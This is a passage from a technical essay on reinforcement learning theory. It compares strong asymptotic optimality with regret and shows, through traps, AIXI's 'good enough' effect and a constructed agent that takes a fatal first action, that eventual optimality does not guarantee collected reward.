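# Strong asymptotic optimality versus efficacy: the agent that ends itself on the first step, and what eventual optimality guarantees

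## The learner, its environment and how its performance is scored

Strong asymptotic optimality is a standard of performance in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards how to act in unfamiliar environments. Roughly, an agent meets the standard if it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. Even an agent that destroys itself on its first step can meet the standard, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more reward.

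In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that one agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a very large class of environments, but warned that this "is not a guarantee of efficacy", where efficacy is the reward an agent actually collects. The problem comes from the point at which the definition starts comparing the agent with an ideal rival.

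### Histories, policies and environments

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_t$ is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$, so $h_1$ is empty. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible course of events, and "with probability 1" refers to those probabilities.

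A policy in this sense stays fixed while the agent learns, but the history it acts on changes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a single policy can act one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones. One policy can therefore cover everything an agent learns. The agent also gets only one run, and the environment does not restart after a failure as a video game would.

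### Value, and why it needs rescaling

Over an endless run the sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theory attaches a weight $\gamma_k$ to the reward at step $k$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given a history $h_t$, is then the expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, divided by all the weight that remains:

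$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_t\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ is the highest value any policy could obtain from that same history. The policy that obtains it can be tailored to the true environment from the start, so it may be one that no learner could have found.

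The division by $\Gamma_t$ looks like bookkeeping, but no statement about limits would mean anything without it. Because the weights have a finite sum, the weight still to come shrinks towards zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the weight from step 100 onwards adds up to about 0.00027. Undivided, the values of the best and the worst policy at step 100 could differ by no more than that, and by step 200 the difference would be below one hundred-millionth. Every policy's value would converge to zero, so would every gap between two policies, and every agent would be optimal in the limit. After the division, a reward of 1 at every future step has value 1 whether the agent is at step 1 or step 1,000,000. For geometric discounting the formula reduces to

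$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \,\middle|\, h_t\right],$$

which is the form that Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use.

A limit statement about rescaled value concerns only the far future, which has almost no weight when value is measured from the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ again, everything from step 100 onwards makes up about 0.003 per cent of the total weight at the first step. An agent can therefore do perfectly on rescaled value in the limit and very badly on value measured from the first step.

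### The effective horizon

Such an agent needs to look as far ahead as its effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. Since rewards never exceed 1, whatever happens beyond that point can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$.

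Under geometric discounting the ratio is $\gamma^k$, so the horizon is $\log \varepsilon / \log \gamma$, rounded up. Covering all but 1 per cent of the weight takes 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The ratio does not depend on the step number $t$, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. The horizon is therefore bounded, meaning that for each $\varepsilon$ some fixed number of steps is enough at all times. Rewards beyond a bounded horizon still carry some weight, unlike rewards beyond a finite one.

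Other discount functions give a growing horizon. With weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is exactly $1/t$, and covering all but 1 per cent of it takes $99t$ steps, which is 990 at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for such functions partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted with age. The choice of function affects what an agent can achieve, because an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age has to learn about ever longer stretches of future and explore for ever longer stretches of time.

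### Three ways of being optimal in the end

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definition at issue here, at first for deterministic environments. In its general form, a policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,\ \text{with probability 1,}$$

along the histories that $\pi$ itself produces in $\nu$. Kim and Lee count this among the strongest forms of optimality in the theory of universal agents, and they prove a slightly looser version for their own agent, in which the gap need only settle at or below some chosen $\varepsilon$.

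Two weaker versions are also in use. Weak asymptotic optimality applies the same limit to the average of the gap over all steps so far:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_k)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_k)\right)\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step $t$, taken over all the histories the agent might have had by then, to go to zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, note that this is equivalent to requiring that the probability of a gap larger than any given size goes to zero. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses asymptotic optimality in mean for agents that learn to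 play against one another.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the strong and weak definitions with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and fixed odds. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing; arm 0 pays 1 with probability 1/3. The best policy always pulls arm 1, so the optimal value is 2/3 after every history. An agent stuck on arm 0 has value 1/3 and always remains 1/3 below the optimum. In this bandit, strong asymptotic optimality means that the probability of pulling arm 1 tends to 1. The weak version requires only that the share of pulls spent on arm 1 tends to 1.

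If this bandit were the only environment in the class, an agent that always pulled arm 1 would pass both tests. If the class also included a second bandit with the odds swapped, that agent would fail there permanently. The agent needs to learn only because it must pass "for every environment in the class".

A strongly optimal agent can also keep exploring. Suppose it pulls arm 0 with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, independently each time. With probability 1, it will pull arm 0 infinitely often, but its gap at step $t$ is at most $1/(3t)$, because value averages over the random choices the agent has yet to make.

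Strong asymptotic optimality implies both of the weaker properties. If the gap goes to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, its expectation goes to zero too. Leike observes that neither weaker property implies the other. In the bandit, for example, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent that pulls arm 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls arm 0. The fraction of steps on which it pulls arm 0 goes to zero, so it is weakly asymptotically optimal. But its value falls short by at least 1/30 at each of those steps, so the expected gap does not go to zero.

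The example for the converse divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of block $n$, the agent decides with probability $1/n$ to spend the whole block on arm 0, which makes it a bad block. The chance that a given step falls in a bad block shrinks to zero over time, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. But with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks, and each takes up about half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average gap keeps returning to around 1/6.

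### Scoring from here, or from the start

In all three definitions, both values take the agent's own current history as their argument. The agent is therefore compared only with the best that could be done from whatever position its own actions have led to. In the ordinary bandit this makes no difference, because the machine stays the same whatever the agent has done.

If the machine also has a third lever, which gives no reward and permanently cuts the odds on the other two to 1/10 and 1/20, then pulling it puts the agent in a trap. A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which reward is low whatever it does. An agent that pulls the third lever on its first step, and the better of the two damaged levers ever after, has a value of 1/10 from step 2 onwards. The optimal value from those histories is also 1/10, so the gap is zero, and by the strong definition the agent is doing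 as well in this environment as one that never touched the third lever. How the machine came to be damaged does not affect the result, but an agent that kept to the 1/20 lever would still fail the definition.

Regret is the usual measure that does take this into account. It is the expected reward lost, from the first step on, compared with the best policy for the true environment. Leike defines the regret of $\pi$ over the first $m$ steps in an environment $\mu$, without discounting, as

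$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

The rival policy $\pi'$ starts from the empty history, and its own actions shape the history that follows. On the three-lever machine it collects 2/3 per step, so over 1,000 steps the agent that damaged the machine has a regret of about 567, and the regret keeps rising by more than half a unit per step. This agent therefore doesn't achieve the usual aim of sublinear regret, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero.

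An agent can make many ordinary mistakes and still have a regret per step that goes to zero. If it wastes its first 900 pulls on arm 0 of the undamaged bandit and never errs again, its regret stops growing at 300. Its gap goes to zero too, so both ways of scoring give the same result. The results differ for the agent with the broken machine because its one mistake lowers its reward at every later step.

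Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They object that comparing the agent with a rival along the agent's own sequence of states doesn't account for whether the rival would have reached better ones, and they cite asymptotic optimality as an example of such a comparison. They instead start the agent and its rival in the same state and let each follow its own sequence of states from there.

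Authors use the word "regret" for different comparisons. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines it as the sum of the gaps between optimal and actual value at the states the agent itself visits. That sum can stay small for an agent in a trap. The paper acknowledges that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and has no restart.

### Environments with and without traps

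Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by restricting the environments. The standard restriction starts with the Markov decision process, in which the odds of what comes next depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the agent's action. The two-armed bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state.

Leike calls such a process ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, and weakly communicating if, for any two states, some policy does. Two rooms joined by a door that opens from both sides form a weakly communicating process, but not an ergodic one, because a policy that never opens the door never reaches the other room. Cohen and colleagues (2020), however, call a process ergodic when a suitable policy can reach every state from every other, which is closer to Leike's weaker condition. Under either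 condition there are no traps. The three-lever machine satisfies neither, because no policy repairs it.

Plaut and colleagues say that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Most work on strong asymptotic optimality does not make this assumption. It usually considers the class of all computable environments, which are those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. This class includes environments that never revisit a state. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, since no point in a conversation ever recurs. The class also includes unusual cases, such as an environment that gives reward only when the agent correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite.

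The class is this broad partly for philosophical reasons. If physics is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise, then Lattimore and Hutter regard this as the largest class of interest, and it is a mild assumption that the true environment belongs to it. But the class contains every trap that anyone could program. It includes the three-lever machine and an otherwise identical machine whose third lever does no damage and gives more reward than the other two. An agent that has never pulled the third lever has no observations that distinguish the two machines.

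## Before 2011: why learners could not be asked to match the best possible start

Marcus Hutter, who developed the theory of universal agents, captured the problem of irreversible choices made without evidence in two very simple environments. These environments show why theorists stopped comparing a learner with the best policy from the first step.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first considered the more ambitious goal of a single policy that collects almost as much total reward in every environment as any other policy could, with a shortfall that becomes negligible over a long lifetime. Such a policy would have sublinear regret in every environment.

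A pure predictor, which only guesses the next bit of a sequence, can reach this goal. If it gives some initial credence to every computable rule, it will make more errors than the best possible predictor, but the excess grows no faster than the square root of the best predictor's error count. A wrong guess adds one error and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged, whereas a wrong action can change everything that follows.

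In the environment $\mu_1$, taking action $\alpha$ on the first step leads to hell, where the reward is 0 at every step, and taking action $\beta$ leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step. In $\mu_2$ their effects are swapped. Nothing the agent does after the first step changes its reward.

A deterministic policy has to choose its first action from the empty history, which is the same in both environments. If it chooses $\alpha$, then after $m$ steps in $\mu_1$ it has collected no reward, while the best policy has collected $m$. Its regret is therefore $m$ in $\mu_1$ and 0 in $\mu_2$. If it chooses $\beta$, its regret is 0 in $\mu_1$ and $m$ in $\mu_2$.

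| First action | Regret in $\mu_1$ | Regret in $\mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $m$ | 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0 | $m$ |
| $\alpha$ with probability $p$ | $pm$ | $(1-p)m$ |

Tossing a coin helps only a little. The regrets in the last row always add up to $m$, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. A fair coin makes both $m/2$, which halves the worst-case regret, but that regret still grows in proportion to time. It is also an average, since on any single run the agent loses either nothing or everything. Randomising helps less when there are more actions. If there are ten actions and only one leads to heaven, an agent that picks evenly among them has a regret of $0.9m$, and no policy can guarantee less in all ten versions of the environment. Leike uses Hutter's pair to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in the general reinforcement learning problem, and in this sense the problem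 is not learnable.

The agent can tell from the first reward exactly which environment it is in, but this information comes one step too late. Few learning problems could be easier, so slow learning is not to blame. Hutter's paper also has an example in which learning really is slow, where one action out of a large number $N$ gives a reward and the rest give nothing, so any learner may need $N-1$ failed attempts to find it. That loss is bounded and stops mattering over a long enough life, whereas the loss in hell grows without limit.

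Hutter responded by proposing to count the steps in the agent's own history at which it acts differently from an agent that has the same history but knows the true environment. A wrong first action in the heaven-and-hell pair then counts as one wrong decision instead of a loss of $m$. Hutter called this fairer in his 2000 paper, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Under this proposal, an agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected fraction of wrong decisions goes to zero. This is close to weak asymptotic optimality, but it measures wrong actions instead of gaps in value.

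Hutter claimed that his agent, AIXI, would meet this standard in every environment "of relevance", but he had no proof. He identified the main obstacle himself. AIXI's beliefs are sure to become accurate only about the actions it takes, but choosing well also requires accurate beliefs about the actions it does not take.

### The self-optimizing theorem

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent starts with a prior that gives every environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to 1. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by their current weights. AIXI's prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones.

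In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter looked for classes of environments in which a Bayes-optimal agent can be relied on. He called a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. In the simplest version of his theorem, the agent has a known lifespan of $m$ steps, reward is counted from the first step, and the policy may depend on $m$. If any such policies are self-optimizing in a class, the Bayes-optimal ones are too.

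The proof takes one line. Suppose some rival policy $\tilde\pi$ has a regret of at most $\Delta$ in every environment of the class, and write $\pi^B$ for the Bayes-optimal policy. If $\mu$ is the true environment, then

$$w(\mu)\,R_m(\pi^B,\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\pi^B,\nu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\Delta .$$

The first step holds because regret is never negative, so adding the other environments cannot lower the total. The second holds because $\pi^B$ has, by definition, the highest weighted average reward and therefore the lowest weighted average regret. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ gives a regret of at most $\Delta/w(\mu)$. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1 per cent, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is at most 100 times the rival's bound. This factor may be large, but it does not grow with $m$.

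No rival has sublinear regret in both heaven-and-hell environments, so the theorem is no use there. It is useful for ergodic Markov decision processes, which Hutter defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often. The rival he constructs acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the probability of every transition, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. The random phase takes up $m^{-1/3}$ of the agent's life, and the estimation error is also of order $m^{-1/3}$. In a life of a million steps, the agent would explore for about 10,000, and each source of loss would be about 1 per cent, times a constant that depends on the environment. Acting at random cannot trap the agent in these environments. When every mistake is reversible, it is reasonable to ask a learner to match the best possible start, at least on average over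 a long life.

### Whose history?

Hutter's other version of the theorem uses discounted value, and it has caused more trouble. In Leike's formulation, $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi$ is any policy. Suppose there is a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ such that, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}(h_t)\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1 on the histories that } \pi \text{ produces in } \mu .$$

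Then the gap between $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)$ and the Bayes-optimal agent's value $V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_t)$ also goes to zero, on those same histories.

Here $\pi$ produces the history up to step $t$. Then $\pi_t$ takes over and has to do nearly as well as possible from there in any environment of the class. The theorem guarantees the same for a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over at step $t$. The proof is the same as before, with current weights in place of prior ones, but it must also show that the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, because the argument divides by it. In the true environment, the expected value of the weight's reciprocal never rises, and a non-negative quantity of that kind converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight stays away from zero.

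Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion, because Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI does not make explicit how the histories arise. If some policy becomes optimal in every environment on its own history, it follows only that the Bayes-optimal agent would do well on that policy's history. The theorem is easy to misread as showing that the Bayes-optimal agent also becomes optimal on its own history. Hutter's 2002 paper includes a warning about this in a remark after the theorem. The conclusion holds for any action history that satisfies the condition, and since the Bayes-optimal agent's own history is hard to characterise, one usually has to prove the condition for all histories.

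For example, a machine might have two levers. Lever A always pays 1/2. Lever B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of $q$. One pull of B would reveal which is true. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, that pull lowers the agent's value by 0.05 if B always pays 0 and raises it by 0.5 if B always pays 1. The pull is worthwhile only if $0.5q > 0.05(1-q)$, or $q > 1/11$.

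An agent with $q = 0.01$ therefore never pulls B. If B is the good lever, the agent's value stays at 1/2 forever, when it could have been 1. But if some other policy had pulled B once before handing over the machine, the same agent would have kept pulling it, and so would have been optimal on that history.

A growing effective horizon removes the problem in this machine. With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, a wasted pull at step $t$ lowers the rescaled value by only $1/(2(t+1))$, which shrinks as $t$ grows, while the possible gain stays at 1/2. For the agent with $q = 0.01$, the best time to try lever B is around step 196, and from the next step on the agent's gap is zero whatever reward B gives.

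Hutter's argument for ergodic decision processes with finitely many states works the same way. He takes $\pi_t$ to be a policy that ignores everything before step $t$, explores for a while, and then acts on what it has found. In any one of these processes, a fixed number of steps is enough to explore to a given accuracy. As the horizon grows, those steps' share of the remaining weight shrinks toward zero, so exploring loses almost no value. Because $\pi_t$ ignores the earlier history, the condition holds for every history, including the Bayes-optimal agent's own, so that agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of such processes.

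The result requires the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to approach 1, as it does for $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$. Geometric discounting fails this requirement, and under a bounded horizon an unfavourable prior can stop the agent from ever exploring.

Leike points out that an agent cannot get strong asymptotic optimality in larger classes by exploring first and switching to the Bayes-optimal policy once that policy is close enough to optimal. The agent does not know the true environment, so it cannot check whether the policy is close enough.

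### The "good enough" effect

AIXI cannot rely on such a restricted class, since its prior covers every computable environment. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter conjectured that AIXI was still weakly asymptotically optimal, and Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. Orseau's result applies to every Bayesian agent with a static prior over the computable environments, meaning a prior whose weights are fixed in advance and then changed only by Bayes' rule.

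Suppose we change the two-lever machine so that lever B pays nothing at first but may improve at some unknown step and pay 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never improving, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to B improving at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. A pull that pays nothing rules out an improvement at or before that step. After an unsuccessful pull at step 4, the later steps have a combined probability of 1/17. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is below the threshold of 1/11, so the agent will never pull B again. If B improves at step 100, the agent will keep collecting 1/2 per step from the other lever, although B would pay 1.

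Orseau called this the good enough effect: the agent judges its current course good enough and expects too little reward from further exploration to justify it. The general proof has to cover every prior over the computable environments. It also has to cover growing horizons, under which a single pull would take up an ever smaller share of the remaining weight. In Leike's version, action $\beta$ always gives reward 1/2, while action $\alpha$ starts a detour with no reward. A detour that begins at step $t$ lasts long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that means 66 steps at step 1,000 and 132 steps at step 1,000,000. If the horizon grows, the detour gets longer too, so the share of the remaining weight lost to exploration doesn't shrink.

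Call this environment $\mu$, and suppose the Bayes-optimal agent takes the detour infinitely often. Each time it sets out, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. A Bayesian agent's forecast of the value of its own policy becomes accurate in the long run, so its forecast at those moments would also have to go to zero.

But the forecast cannot fall that far. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and nothing in the history contradicts it, its weight never drops below the prior weight $w(\mu)$. Whenever the agent is free to choose, it could earn 1/2 at every step in $\mu$ by taking $\beta$, so the best available policy has a forecast value of at least $w(\mu)/2$. For example, if $w(\mu)$ is one in a thousand, the forecast never falls below one in two thousand. This lower bound contradicts the supposition, so there must be a last detour.

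A second environment is identical to $\mu$ up to some step $t_0$ after that last detour, but from then on $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 at every step. It belongs to the class because a program for $\mu$ can compute it once the number $t_0$ is added. The two environments differ only in what $\alpha$ does from $t_0$ onwards, and the agent no longer takes $\alpha$, so it receives the same observations and rewards as in $\mu$. It gets 1/2 per step forever, while the optimal value is 1. The gap stays at 1/2 from $t_0$ onwards, so the agent fails strong asymptotic optimality, weak asymptotic optimality and asymptotic optimality in mean.

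The agent could take $\alpha$ at any moment and would be rewarded at once, so traps do not cause this failure. AIXI fails even by the more lenient standard that Hutter had proposed.

It is less clear whether this counts against AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) maintains that the behaviour is still the most rational one. A good argument for that view is that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises an average over environments, and an environment that changes at a single arbitrary late step contributes very little to that average. Asymptotic optimality requires success in each environment separately, however little weight the agent gives it, so the agent would have to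 keep exploring even when it expects the exploration to be a waste.

AIXI still predicts accurately along the course it actually follows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by extending AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. If the truth is among the hypotheses such an agent considers, its predictions converge to the truth, even in a world that keeps changing or contains traps. The paper also proves that when several of these agents interact, they converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. The agent in Orseau's environment also predicts its rewards correctly, and its policy is a best response to its beliefs, but it gets half the reward it could have had.

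## 2011 to 2019: an agent that ends itself on the first step passes the test

Orseau's result meant that Bayesian agents such as AIXI do not become optimal in every computable environment, even on average. Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could, and defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality to answer the question. Straight after the definitions, they noted that an agent that enters a "hell" state it cannot escape counts as optimal under both, because from then on no policy does better than its own. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

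In 2011 no known agent met the strong definition in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can, at least when the discount function is computable. As in Orseau's argument, such a policy would eventually have to give up long explorations, and would then miss any later improvement that only they could reveal. A policy that chooses at random can avoid this, because its probability of exploring can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues used this in 2019 to build the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, and proved it strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that its effective horizon is bounded.

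Right after the proof, Cohen and colleagues returned to the old caveat that an agent that ends itself on the first step, and then receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, is asymptotically optimal "but not very useful". The heaven-and-hell pair shows that no learner can guarantee bounded regret when there are many possible traps. They therefore asked only that a learner "make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in" by identifying the optimal policy in the limit.

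### An environment with one fatal action

Suppose an environment has two actions. "Wait" gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it. "Stop" gives a reward of 0, and every later reward is also 0, whatever the agent does. The best policy is always to wait, but our agent stops on the first step.

Before its first action the optimal value is 1 and the agent's value is 0, so the gap is 1, the largest there can be. After that, no policy can earn anything from the agent's history, so both values are 0:

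$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t=1,\\ 0 & \text{if } t\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

The discount function makes no difference here, because a constant stream of rewards has the same rescaled value under any discount. Nothing is random either, so the expected gap equals the actual gap.

| Standard | Quantity that must go to zero | For the agent that stops | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
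| Strong asymptotic optimality | Gap at step $t$ | 1 at step 1, then 0 | Yes |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Average gap over $n$ steps | $1/n$ | Yes |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | Expected gap at step $t$ | 1 at step 1, then 0 | Yes |
| Sublinear regret | Regret over $m$ steps, divided by $m$ | $m/m = 1$ | No |

The agent that ends itself passes the first three tests sooner than almost any real learner would. A much better agent can fail them. Suppose a third action, "coast", gives a reward of 0.99 and does no harm. An agent that always coasts collects 990 in its first 1,000 steps, while the agent that ends itself collects nothing. But the coasting agent's gap is 0.01 at every step, so it fails all three tests.

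Making a mistake fatal can even make a failing agent pass the test. Suppose an agent takes "stop" with probability 1 per cent on each step and otherwise waits. If "stop" only lost it the reward for that step, its gap would be 0.01 forever and it would fail. But because "stop" is fatal, the agent eventually takes it with probability 1, on average at step 100. Its gap is about 0.09 until then (with $\gamma = 0.9$) and zero afterwards. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, even though it collects an average of 99 units of reward over infinitely many steps.

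### From one environment to all of them

This argument is incomplete. The definition requires the gap to vanish in every environment of the class, but "stop" is fatal in only some of them. In others it may do nothing or be the best action. An agent that stops and then does nothing more passes in the environment above, but it fails in an ordinary bandit, where there is still something to learn. Cohen and colleagues do not address this in their brief remark. The construction below completes the argument, and it is not taken from their paper or from Lattimore and Hutter's.

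The agent's policy $\pi$ can be built from any policy $\rho$ that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, such as Inq. On step 1, $\pi$ takes "stop". From step 2 onwards, it acts as $\rho$ would if step 2 were the first step. Formally, $\pi$ is a single policy, since a policy can follow one rule on short histories and another on long ones.

Let $\nu$ be the true environment and let $e$ be the observation and reward that follow the first action. What remains of $\nu$ after that is itself an environment, $\nu_e$. It responds to a history $h'$ and an action $a$ just as $\nu$ responds when "stop" and $e$ came first:

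$$\nu_e(\,\cdot \mid h'a)=\nu(\,\cdot \mid \text{stop},\,e,\,h'a).$$

A program for $\nu$ becomes a program for $\nu_e$ if it puts the fixed string "stop, $e$" in front of every history it receives. So $\nu_e$ is computable and belongs to the class, which means that the gap of $\rho$ in $\nu_e$ goes to zero with probability 1. From step 2 onwards, $\pi$ does in $\nu$ exactly what $\rho$ does in $\nu_e$, and the best rival is the same too. Therefore

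$$V^{*}_{\nu}(\text{stop},e,h')-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\text{stop},e,h')=V^{*}_{\nu_e}(h')-V^{\rho}_{\nu_e}(h')\to 0$$

with probability 1, whatever $e$ was. If rewards are fractions, as Cohen and colleagues assume, there are only countably many possibilities for $e$, so the gap of $\pi$ goes to zero with probability 1 overall. Hence $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and wherever "stop" is fatal it earns nothing.

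The equation is exact for geometric discounting because the rescaled weights are the same at every step. For other discount functions, $\pi$'s step count is one higher than $\rho$'s, so $\rho$ must be strongly optimal for the weights shifted by one step. Inq still qualifies, because a bounded horizon stays bounded after the shift.

The fresh start is necessary because the guarantee for $\rho$ covers only the histories that $\rho$ itself produces. If $\rho$ never begins with "stop", it could do anything on histories that begin that way, so overwriting $\rho$'s first action would not be enough.

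The argument also works only if the class contains every environment that can remain after a finite history. A small class may not meet this condition. Suppose its only environment has the actions "left" and "right", and whichever action the agent takes first gives reward 1 from then on, while the other gives 0. Always going left is optimal. An agent that goes right on step 1 and then starts that policy afresh will go left forever and get no more reward, although continuing to go right would have given it 1 at every step. This cannot happen in the class of all computable environments, because that class also contains an environment in which "right" is always rewarded, and $\rho$ has to learn to do well there.

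Every agent, including $\pi$, does badly in one of the heaven-and-hell environments, but which one depends on the agent. Here we can choose the environment first. For any computable environment in which some first action is fatal, there is a strongly asymptotically optimal policy that is certain to take that action, however much reward the alternatives give. So if we know only that an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, we can't be sure it will get any reward in that environment.

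A stricter limit does not rule out such an agent. Lattimore and Hutter compare their definition with one they describe as substantially stronger, under which the gap must vanish along every infinite history, including those the policy would never produce. If a policy meets this stronger definition, it will still meet it after we change its first action to "stop". The value at step 2 or later depends only on what the policy does from that step on, so the change affects only the gap at step 1.

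### A billion idle steps

The construction also works when the bad behaviour lasts longer than one step. An agent can follow any policy for its first $N$ steps and then start $\rho$ afresh. The same proof applies because there are countably many histories of length $N$, and the environment that remains after each one is computable. An agent's behaviour over any finite number of steps therefore doesn't affect whether it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

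An agent can lose a lot of reward this way even if it survives. Suppose the two-armed bandit has an extra lever that gives no reward and changes nothing. An agent pulls this lever a billion times and then starts learning with $\rho$. It has lost about 667 million units of reward compared with always pulling the better arm, but it is still strongly asymptotically optimal. Its good behaviour all comes so late that it has almost no weight when value is measured from the first step.

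Sublinear regret rules out the agent that stops but not the idle agent, because the idle agent loses only a fixed amount. Majeed (2021) makes a similar complaint in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* about scoring an agent by its average reward in the limit. This favours "lazy" agents, because an agent that does well only at the end scores as highly as one that did well throughout. To reject the idle agent, a standard has to measure the actual size of the loss or give more weight to early rewards.

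Conversely, an agent that acts perfectly for a billion steps and then pulls the worse arm forever is not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses. So watching an agent for a finite time can neither confirm nor refute that it is asymptotically optimal. Aslanides (2017) explains in *AIXIjs* why theorists accept this. An agent needs time to learn its environment, and how much time depends on the environment, so no fixed step would be a fair moment to test it in all of them.

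Aslanides nevertheless concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments, because every policy satisfies it once the agent has fallen into a trap. That reasoning holds for a trap like death, where nothing the agent does matters, but not for the damaged three-lever machine. Leike also advises taking the property "with a grain of salt", but considers it the only nontrivial objective standard available for the general problem.

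### The same flaw in PAC guarantees

For finite Markov decision processes, theorists can say something about how long learning takes. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that lives through one unbroken run without resets, and counted the steps at which its value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value. In the notation of *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the count is

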